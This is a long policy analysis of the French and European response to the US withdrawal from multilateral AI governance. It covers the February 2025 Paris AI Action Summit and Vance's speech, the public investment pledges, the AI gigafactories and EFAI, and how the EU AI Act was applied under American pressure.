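# The French and European answer to the US turn away from multilateral AI governance

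## The Paris summit of February 2025: the American refusal and the European replies

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, bringing together governments, companies and researchers. It closed with a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China, India and every member of the European Union signed the statement, but the United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance used his speech to attack European regulation. The refusal was an early and public sign that Washington was turning away from multilateral AI governance, meaning rules, standards or commitments on AI, binding or not, that many states agree on together.

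France and the EU replied in speeches that day. By December 2026 they had also provided public money for AI, kept but softened an AI law, and made international agreements that did not need a US signature. President Emmanuel Macron speaks only for France, while Ursula von der Leyen heads the European Commission, which proposes EU law for all 27 member states.

The summits began with a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris attended, and the United States signed the closing declaration alongside China and the EU. Its signatories warned of "catastrophic" harm and of AI that departs from human intent, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. In Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, describing how they would test for and contain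 dangerous capabilities. The G7, which includes the United States, had also agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima AI Process.

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Within days he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and signed a new order that prioritised American leadership in AI. JD Vance arrived in Paris three weeks after the inauguration, on his first foreign trip as vice president.

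### The statement and the two refusals

The signatories of the Paris statement committed themselves to very little, accepting no limit on any AI system and no duty to legislate. In the text published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they affirm six priorities: wider access to AI; open, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and coordination in international governance. They announce a platform for public-interest AI (which became Current AI), welcome an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and back a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirm a promise from the UN's Global Digital Compact to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. On safety, they commend the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note"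 the voluntary commitments made there.

The Canadian list has 58 states, including five of the G7's seven members, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two bodies, so a few states probably joined late. The EU's governments had settled their position beforehand. The Council of the European Union's notice *End of written procedure* (2025) records their unanimous vote on the evening of 6 February, after two extensions of the procedure.

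The British government gave only a thin explanation for not signing. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and failed to address "harder questions" on national security, according to Hallam's (2025) report for the German broadcaster DW, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Britain thus objected that the text was too vague, which is nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint about Europe.

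Washington gave no official reason for its refusal, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, so most accounts interpret the refusal in light of Vance's speech. French Tech Journal's *AI Summit For Action Day 2* reports that the American delegation rejected provisions that might impose compliance burdens on US companies. The final text contains no such provisions, so this can at most describe an earlier draft or a concern about what the text might lead to.

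*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk (the possibility that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity), AI's environmental impact, or the United Nations. If the report is right, the hosts resisted on two of the three points, since the final text repeatedly mentions the UN and the environment. It does not mention existential risk, but the French organisers had little wish to discuss that either.

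### Vance's argument

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes and made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and AI policy would favour workers.

1. AI is a new industrial revolution, and the worst mistake would be to miss it.
2. Heavy regulation at this stage deters newcomers and protects established companies.
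3. So governments should regulate lightly at home, and should stop burdening American companies abroad.
4. Separately, governments that police opinion online will turn AI into an instrument of censorship.

Vance's argument starts with a claim about priorities. In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he says he has come to discuss "AI opportunity" and dismisses "hand-wringing about safety". He then grants that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but says that "focus matters".

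His second step was to say that those demanding safety rules most aggressively were very often companies that already led the market. To show the effect of regulation on newcomers, he cited the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which he said left small firms with endless legal costs and led some to block European users. His third step concerned the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. He said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". He did not name the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that deals with the summit's subject.

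As an example of bias, Vance recalled American image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and he promised that AI systems built in America would never restrict citizens' free speech. Without naming China, he warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states. He also complained that allies were driving reliable power off their grids while AI needed more of it. He said America wanted partners and that other countries could follow its model "if it makes sense for your nations".

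Adam Thierer made the fullest case for the speech on the day it was given, in the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. R Street is a free-market think tank in Washington, and Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try a new technology without first asking a regulator. He thought the Biden approach rested on fear, and that earlier summits had given a platform to groups that wanted to slow or pause AI. He saw the offer of partnership as the most important part of the speech. He argued that if layers of regulation hold back American companies in Europe, Chinese companies will take their place rather than European ones, and bring an authoritarian state's influence over what people may say. The timing helped his argument, because in January the Chinese startup DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model, and shares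 of the chipmaker Nvidia had dropped 17%.

This fills a gap in Vance's third step, which otherwise gives American shareholders a stronger reason than Europeans to object to European law. Hodges (2025), writing in the conservative Daily Signal, added that Vance had warned Big Tech as well as Brussels and Beijing, and the passage about incumbents supports this.

Two points look weak. Thierer blames regulation for Europe's shortage of large technology companies, but he cites only another commentator's verdict, not a measurement, and a fragmented market or slow permits (which Macron and von der Leyen themselves complained about) would produce the same shortage. The incumbents point is also hard to reconcile with the attack on the Digital Services Act. That law puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms, most of them American, so someone who distrusts incumbents has no obvious reason to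 object to it. The GDPR would have been a better example because it also binds small firms.

### Were the European speeches a reply?

Macron made his best-known remarks on simplification the evening before Vance spoke, so they cannot have been a reply to his speech, although many accounts present both Macron and von der Leyen as answering Vance. According to the journalist David Sanger, who was in the room as the pool reporter taking notes for the rest of the press, Macron opened briefly, the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi spoke at length, and Vance took the stage at 10:50 (Sanger, 2025, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*). Von der Leyen spoke after Vance, and Macron gave the closing address after Vance had left.

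That first speech was an investment pitch. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France and boasted of the country's nuclear electricity, answering Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". He also promised to simplify procedures. Press reports quoted him as saying that Europe must "resynchronize" with the world; the official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), has "synchronize with the rest of the world". Either way, he was talking about authorisations, clinical trials and other procedures that take too long. His remedy was the method France had used to rebuild Notre-Dame, with a fixed deadline, streamlined procedures and one person in charge. He named no law that he wanted to repeal, and earlier in the same speech, in French, he had promised to go on defending copyright and protecting children.

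He also urged European companies to buy European technology, calling that preference "a good reflex". Vance probably did not welcome this, since he wanted America to be everyone's partner of choice.

On 11 February Macron came closer to a rebuttal. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said shortly after Vance spoke, according to an agency report published in the Oman Observer as *AI development ‘needs rules’, says Macron* (2025). (Agence Europe attributes almost the same words to Modi, probably by mistake.) Macron wanted international governance to continue, and a framework that would protect privacy and creative work and prevent the use of AI for mass control. He argued, as Hallam reports it, that people will reject a technology they think unreliable. On this view, the right kind of regulation speeds AI up because it builds the trust that leads people to adopt it.

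In the same address, Macron favoured cutting red tape, which a government can do while keeping its protections. But his argument does not distinguish existing rules that build trust from those that only cause delay, and Europeans and Americans disagree mostly about which rules are which. The disagreement did not extend to new legislation, as the same agency report describes a shared view at the summit that 2025 was not the year for new AI regulation.

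Von der Leyen's speech is harder to call a rebuttal. The prepared text of *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, which she delivered with few changes, does not mention Vance, the Digital Services Act or the GDPR. Most of it promotes a European style of AI that is strong in industrial applications, cooperative and open source, and she used it to announce InvestAI, her €200 billion investment plan. She defended regulation in a few sentences, arguing that AI needs people's confidence and must be safe, that the AI Act provides one set of safety rules for 450 million people "instead of 27 different national regulations", and that safety is good for business. She then conceded: "we have to cut red tape. And we will."

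French Tech Journal nonetheless describes her as answering Vance, and quotes her as saying "Yes, A.I. needs competition" before going on to collaboration and safety. The "Yes" is not in the prepared text, and it is almost the only evidence, though slight, that she was replying to him live.

That afternoon, however, von der Leyen met Vance at the American ambassador's residence and, in front of reporters, praised the part of his speech that called for optimism. Sanger noted that she did not mention the "gaping divide on strategy". Her restraint was not simply timidity toward Washington, since she had already issued a statement on steel tariffs that Sanger called "blistering". In the Brussels outlet Eunews, Bortoletto (2025) wrote that the Commission "appeared to align with Washington". At Fortune, the headline over the Associated Press story by Adamson and Madhani (2025), *JD Vance says AI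 is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, even attributed to Vance the promise to cut red tape, which was von der Leyen's line and does not appear in the transcript of his speech.

Still, her argument about 27 sets of rules answers one of Vance's points, whether or not she meant it to. If the realistic alternative to an EU law is a separate law in each member state, a single law lowers compliance costs, especially for the small firms he was worried about. The argument does not answer someone who thinks that most of those national laws should not exist either. It also depends on member states passing their own laws without the Act, which she assumed but did not argue.

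### Other Europeans

The Brussels press split along familiar lines over Vance's speech. Agence Europe's *At AI Summit in Paris, J.D. Vance warns EU against excessive regulation* called it "highly biased". Brussels Signal's *US VP Vance slams EU censorship at Paris AI summit* (2025) described von der Leyen as "visibly stunned" while she listened, which makes her warmth that afternoon more striking. The European Conservative's *JD Vance Chides von der Leyen for Censorship and Overregulation* sided with Vance and interpreted his remark about power grids as deserved criticism of Germany for closing its nuclear plants.

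French deputies had heard a similar complaint six days earlier. At a National Assembly hearing on 5 February, Benoît Tabaka, the head of public policy at Google France, said that unstable European rules, particularly those on AI, were holding back investment in data centres. Google had an obvious interest, but the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) shows that he was asking for settled rules rather than fewer rules.

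Competition officials shared Vance's suspicion of dominant companies but, unlike him, wanted more public oversight in response. At the summit's business day, Benoît Cœuré of the French competition authority said that regulators had to be vigilant because AI carried a risk of monopoly. Bernhard Kluttig of the German economics ministry asked for fair access to the market so that no single player would dominate.

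Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, called the American position a blunt reality check for Europe, according to Weights & Biases' *US and UK Refuse to Sign AI Safety Declaration at Paris Summit*. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a deputy from the far-right National Rally, attacked Macron over sovereignty. He told the government that the president had gone begging at the Grand Palais for €109 billion from Emiratis and Canadians, in an exchange published by the Assemblée nationale as *Souveraineté en matière d’intelligence artificielle*. His objection holds, because foreign capital is an awkward foundation for independence from foreign technology.

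### The complaint that France had dropped safety

Safety researchers were at least as angry with the hosts as with Vance. The Bletchley summit had led to the International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred scientists assessed the evidence on AI's risks. In Paris the report got a side event in a back room, and the summit's final statement does not mention it. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and that the programme had no slot for following up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul.

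That last omission drew the sharpest criticism. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* quotes Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, saying that the declaration "completely ignores" the consensus on risks from smarter-than-human AI. His institute urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, by the blogger Zvi, accused the French and American governments of joining to celebrate the end of the Bletchley process.

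Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, said "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," because AI also offered real opportunities (The News International, *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*, 2025). She told the deputies on 5 February that the aim was to make AI concrete, with examples from health, industry and education, and to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She said that the more people tried AI, the more they would see it as a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than as science fiction. She described the French approach as a third way, distinct from the American and Chinese ones, built on smaller open-source models for specific uses.

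Some outsiders thought the term "AI safety" was confused and that dropping it in Paris was overdue. The Tech Policy Press essay argues that the term had always carried the idea of machines escaping control and threatening human existence, and that policymakers, embarrassed by that idea but afraid to dismiss it, had stretched the term to cover ordinary problems such as cybersecurity and disinformation.

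France already wanted to change the framing in July 2024, months before the American election, so its choice was not a concession to Trump. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) discussed that wish at the time and noted that the French government's AI commission, which Bouverot had co-chaired, had called existential risks hypothetical. Carnegie also warned that France would have to persuade others that it was not simply protecting its own would-be champions. By February 2025 it had not persuaded everyone at home. The newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, described the summit as a vast promotion of France.

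Bouverot's defence would be stronger if the Paris summit had shifted its attention from hypothetical catastrophes to the harms AI was already causing. But according to RUSI, discussion of those harms was also muted.

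## Public-interest AI and public investment

The hosts of the Paris summit offered more on funding than on safety. Macron announced €109 billion and von der Leyen €200 billion, and a group of governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI at the summit with $400 million. The two larger totals consist mostly of money that private or foreign investors said they intended to spend, so they are a poor measure of what European governments themselves did.

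### Current AI and its smaller siblings

Public-interest AI means data, tools and infrastructure built as shared goods and not chiefly for profit. The standard economic argument for funding it is that a company has little reason to collect recordings of a language with few paying customers, or to build an auditing tool that its rivals could use for free, even if many people would benefit. Current AI pools money to fund such projects. It launched with 16% of the $2.5 billion it aims to raise over five years.

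Current AI's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), sets out three areas of work. On data, the partnership plans to open up locally relevant datasets in media, healthcare and education. On openness, it plans to support open standards and tools, and on accountability, it plans to develop ways to audit AI systems and measure their social and environmental effects. Martin Tisné, Current AI's founder, said that AI could improve access to jobs, healthcare and education, "but only if we act now".

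Seven core partners back it: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the AI Collaborative (a philanthropic group that Tisné also leads) and the MacArthur, McGovern and Ford foundations. Eight more countries, including Germany, Kenya, Chile and Switzerland, signed up as "country partners". They committed to supporting the partnership, but not necessarily to funding it. The announcement gives no breakdown of the $400 million, so French taxpayers could be providing most of it or only a small part.

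It also names no board, no first grants and no deadline for delivering anything, which is awkward for a body that lists accountability among its aims. Outsiders can judge its progress only against the $2.5 billion target. Reaching that target would show that Current AI can raise money, but not that anyone uses the datasets and tools it pays for.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that also started at the summit, has a narrower purpose and is easier to judge. Small online platforms often lack the software that large ones use to detect child sexual abuse material, send doubtful cases to a human reviewer and report confirmed ones. ROOST builds such software and releases it as free, open-source code. It began with about $27 million from backers that include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. Discord has since used ROOST to release the engine it built to investigate abuse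 on its own platform, and OpenAI worked with ROOST on downloadable models that sort content according to a platform's own written rules. These are real products, but American companies supplied much of the money and code.

France also launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN's environment and telecommunications agencies. It started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and eleven countries. The coalition is a forum for work on common methods of measuring the energy, water and materials that AI consumes. Members accept no limit on their consumption, and in the week of the launch the French government was trying to attract data centres on a very large scale. Because of France's nuclear electricity, the coalition's aims and the data-centre expansion conflict less than they would in most countries, at least on carbon.

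### The €109 billion

Macron presented the French total as the equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in Washington three weeks earlier. The comparison is fair per inhabitant, at about €1,600 in France and about $1,500 in the United States, although both figures are based on intended investment.

The United Arab Emirates promised between €30 billion and €50 billion for a data-centre campus, and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield promised €20 billion. These two investors account for 64% of the total if the Emirates invest the full €50 billion. The total would be €20 billion lower if they invested only €30 billion. American companies supply part of the rest, including €6 billion from Amazon. The French telecoms group Iliad pledged €3 billion. The French state contributed mostly in kind, with building sites, faster grid connections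 and nuclear power.

Most of the €109 billion was probably still unspent at the end of 2026, which is normal for projects of this size. The largest item was the campus. In May 2025 the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the chipmaker Nvidia and Mistral, France's leading AI developer, chose Fouju, south-east of Paris, as its site. They planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open the campus in 2028, so it could not have supplied any computing power by the end of 2026. Brookfield had given itself until 2030.

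By July 2026, Mistral was already running one of the EU's largest AI data centres at its Paris campus, McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. He added that Mistral had not kept pace with OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

Private investors were to provide €150 billion of InvestAI's €200 billion, or three-quarters, and the EU the other €50 billion.

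The private part came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, an alliance of more than 60 companies organised by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. Its members unveiled it at the Élysée, the French president's residence, and discussed it with von der Leyen and the leaders of fifteen EU countries, according to Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’*. The investors said they had "earmarked" the €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years. Earmarking money is a weaker commitment than signing a contract, and nobody showed how much of the money would have gone into European AI anyway. Some of it may also overlap with the French €109 billion, so adding the two totals could count some money twice.

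Little of the public money was new either. The Commission said its initial funding would come from existing programmes, such as Horizon Europe (for research) and Digital Europe, and that member states could add money from their regional development funds. Moving money to AI is a real decision because it leaves less for other uses, but it did not increase the EU budget.

Von der Leyen set aside €20 billion of InvestAI for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training the most capable models. Such training requires tens of thousands of chips working together, usually in one place. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) in The Next Web, each gigafactory is to have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times the power of the largest data centre then running in the EU. The EU already had a network of smaller "AI factories" attached to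 public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU, the European body that buys and runs those supercomputers, added six sites in October 2025, bringing the network to 19 (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

The selection has been slow. A first call for ideas in 2025 drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, and the Commission planned to open the formal competition by the end of that year. The competition opened on 30 July 2026, nearly eighteen months after the speech in Paris. That was too late for any site chosen through it to be training models by December.

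The plan has also changed since Paris, where von der Leyen spoke of four gigafactories and a €20 billion fund. The July call is for up to seven, with about €10 billion in combined public money from Brussels and the member states and a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors. With seven sites, the average budget per site would fall from €5 billion to about €4.3 billion. Stan reported that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed.

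Even the full €30 billion looks tight. Spread over seven sites with 100,000 chips each, it comes to about €43,000 (some $49,000) per chip, which must also cover the building, cooling and power supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a chip from the company's Blackwell generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, chips alone would take three-fifths to four-fifths of the budget. Bulk discounts or cheaper chips could reduce that share, but newer generations may well cost more. Running costs are a further problem, because electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites.

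European AI firms also worried about who would own the sites. In March 2026, an alliance of national AI associations from Germany, France and eight other EU countries asked for safeguards. Its letter, EAIF's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), called for bidding consortia to be composed in a way that protects technological sovereignty and for European users to get priority access. Both requests imply that the associations feared a European subsidy might build capacity for non-Europeans.

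### The comparison with CERN

Von der Leyen compared the gigafactories with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where European governments share a machine that none of them would have built alone. The comparison holds for the cost of the equipment, since a university or startup cannot buy 100,000 chips but can use a share of them for work it could not otherwise do.

Beyond that, the comparison is weak. CERN's member states pay for it under a treaty, roughly in proportion to their national income, and its physicists publish what they find. Private investors are to put up two-thirds of the money for a gigafactory and will want a return, and a company that trains a model there has no general duty to share it. CERN also concentrates its effort on one site, while the Commission plans to spread up to seven gigafactories across the EU. No private company has ever owned a bigger particle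 accelerator than CERN's, but the best-equipped AI laboratories are private and American, so a shared European machine would have to catch up with them before it could attract the best researchers as CERN does.

### Independence or openness?

If the aim was independence from the United States, the record is poor. Google and Salesforce are core partners of Current AI, foreign capital accounts for most of the €109 billion, and the gigafactories will run on American chips. Newer schemes follow the same pattern. In October 2026 the Commission launched RAISE, through which companies and foundations give European scientists access to models, computing power and software. The first to pledge included Nvidia and Google DeepMind as well as Mistral, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

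Defenders of these projects can answer that independence was never the purpose of most. In the launch announcement, Macron said Current AI would give data and computing power "to a large number of partners", diversify the market and foster innovation worldwide. He also said it would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe", but these can grow with foreign money. On this view, a contribution from Google is a success because a company that dominates the market is helping to pay for tools its smaller competitors can use.

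The reply works well for Current AI and ROOST, because a funder who loses interest cannot take back data or code already published under an open licence. Funders still have limited influence over which datasets get made, and Google is unlikely to be keen on a project that threatens its main business.

It works less well for data centres, because whoever owns or supplies one can raise prices, sell it or cut off service. In its own report, quoted by McNeil, the Commission noted that the EU's five largest cloud providers are all American and warned that relying on them would "expose data to third-country access" and endanger "operational autonomy". A data centre in France with Emirati or Canadian owners reduces dependence on American cloud companies, and French courts and regulators can reach it. But it still depends on American chips, which Washington can restrict through export controls. The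 French investments therefore give Europe more suppliers and more capacity on its own soil without making it independent.

### The Tech Creators summit of December 2026

By late 2026 European leaders were talking more openly about sovereignty. In September a group of experts convened by the German economist Monika Schnitzer had published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera, Aghion and colleagues, 2026). It warned that even if AI goes well, its wealth and strategic leverage "will, by default, concentrate outside of Europe", and called for far-reaching action that same year.

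On 2 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, co-chaired a meeting of technology companies in Paris, which the Élysée announced in *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). Its main result was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory. The Commission founded it with Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Governments are to supply computing time on public machines, and private partners are to supply most of the cash.

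Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that the private partners announced €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* put the initial funding at more than €1 billion and said the lab would start operating in the second quarter of 2027. If the larger figure includes the smaller one, the public share is a little over €200 million.

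Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) estimates the computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night. That would be generous for a university department, but it is about a ninth of the chips planned for a single gigafactory. The estimate deserves some caution because AI agents wrote the summary and no human checked it before publication.

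The CERN comparison fits EFAI much better than it fits the gigafactories. EFAI is a non-profit shared by several governments and meant to do open research. But it is smaller than CERN, and its private commitments for five years total less than CERN spends in one.

EFAI also seems to be late. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, had described a non-profit "European Frontier AI Initiative" that France, Germany and the Commission meant to launch in the first quarter of 2026. CFG supported the idea, with a focus on more reliable models, and thought its success would depend on a clear mission, good security and leaders who understood both the technology and the politics. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported that the project's research plans included "world models", which are systems that learn how the physical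 world behaves. EFAI is also to study these, and it is very likely the same project under a new name with more countries involved. If so, it will open more than a year later than first planned.

Eight large European companies also agreed at the summit to work together on AI. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) said they aimed to "win the AI race", and Yehaiten's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) presented the alliance as a challenge to the United States and China. The same evening, the presidency published an industrial appeal, the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (Élysée, 2026). It is separate from the Paris Call on AI safety, which Macron had convened three weeks earlier.

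Macron urged governments and businesses alike to put more money into AI, and told employers not to let language models take the jobs of their junior staff, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He made the call nearly 22 months after the €109 billion announcement, so he evidently did not think that sum was enough.

The French constitution bars Emmanuel Macron from a third consecutive term, and the country elects his successor in the spring of 2027, the same quarter in which EFAI is due to open. The National Rally, whose candidate reached the second round in 2017 and 2022, has already attacked his reliance on Emirati and Canadian money. A president who acted on that complaint would have to find up to €70 billion elsewhere or accept fewer data centres.

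## The EU AI Act under American criticism

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so its reply to him was how it applied the law afterwards. By December 2026 it was enforcing the rules for the most capable models on schedule, but it had postponed by 16 months the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring. American officials had asked for a pause, but French, German and other European leaders had also wanted a delay, so it may not have been a concession to the Americans.

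### How the Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans those in the highest category. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

High-risk systems are the tier below the banned uses. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on lifts and toys, and an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws cover. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most other systems carry no duties beyond transparency. Chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and generated content must carry a mark that software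 can detect.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines systemic risks as those that come from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, which OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

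Suppose an American company trains such a model in Texas and starts selling access to it in Europe in September 2026. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will cross the threshold. Before release, it must appoint a representative in the EU and prepare the documents required of every provider. It must also test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it discovers, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). After release, it must keep the model secure and report serious incidents, but it does not need a licence at any stage.

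The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can step in later. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order changes and impose a fine, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also restrict access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For banned practices, the maximum is 7% of turnover.

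If the company also runs a chatbot on its model, the transparency duties apply to the chatbot. If a French bank buys a tool built on the same model to decide who gets a loan, that tool is a high-risk system, and the duties for such systems fall mainly on the tool's supplier and the bank.

Many Europeans expected the Act to spread abroad, as the GDPR had. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, calls this the "Brussels effect". A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to build one product to the strictest standard than to maintain several versions, and foreign legislators can borrow from existing text. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) described the Act changing company rules from Washington to Tokyo. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argued that the European rules would offer lessons for other governments even as many of them moved away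 from hard regulation.

The effect is probably weaker for AI than for privacy, because a developer can release a model later in Europe or not at all. In 2024, Meta withheld its image-capable Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

### What Washington objected to

Press reports often merge American complaints about the AI Act with complaints about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how dominant platforms treat their rivals. Nearly all the tariff threats concerned those two laws or digital taxes.

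The administration aimed its most direct attack on the AI Act at the code of practice, a voluntary guide to how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments in April 2025, urging them not to adopt the draft. The mission did not publish the letter. *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, cites an unnamed source who had details of it. According to that source, the mission called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the Act's whole rollout until the American concerns were addressed.

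Critics of the code also said that it created duties the law does not contain. The objection is serious because outside experts drafted the code and the European Parliament never voted on it as legislation. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* when the Commission confirmed the code that August. The administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is overstated, since Meta declined and stayed on the European market, but the incentives meant that companies did not have a free choice.

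Trump himself complained mostly about digital taxes and Europe's platform and competition rules, rather than its AI rules. At Davos in January 2025, he listed cases against Apple, Google and Facebook, none of which concerned AI, and then called European regulation "a form of taxation". On 21 February he signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over digital taxes and fines on American companies, and the accompanying White House fact sheet named the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. On 25 August he again threatened tariffs over digital taxes and the same kinds of platform and competition law.

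Four days before that second threat, the US and the EU had published a joint statement on trade that did not mention the AI Act. In it, they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

In July 2026, American lawmakers asked Trump for a Section 301 investigation covering the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Section 301 allows tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices. The American demands that Euronews reported in August, in *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026), concerned environmental and human rights standards for supply chains.

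Nagrath (2026), writing for the Washington think tank ITIF, makes the economic case against the AI Act in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*. She argues that most of the compliance costs and potential fines fall on American companies because they are the leading suppliers of AI to Europe. In her view, this could deter investment and make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China.

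Nagrath's first step is right, but it describes market shares more than discrimination. Any rule on large models will fall mainly on the country that makes most of them, and Mistral has the same duties for a comparable model. Her second step needs figures to support it. The Commission estimated that its proposed softening of the Act would save all businesses a combined total of up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, which is small compared with what a single large American company spends on data centres. Fines and delayed launches could cost far more, and they support her argument better than paperwork does.

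The Commission usually answered Washington that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory, and that its rules apply to every company regardless of nationality. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that it also refused to withdraw the Code of Practice. Von der Leyen's argument from Paris, that one law is better than 27, holds well for general-purpose models because the AI Office alone supervises them, but less well for high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point, 高 noted.

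### What the EU changed

On 11 February, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission adopted its work programme for 2025 and announced in it that it would withdraw a directive on AI liability it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text.

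The shared date proves little, since the Commission takes weeks to prepare such a programme. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, denied that the Commission had acted under American pressure. Victims will still be able to claim under the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026.

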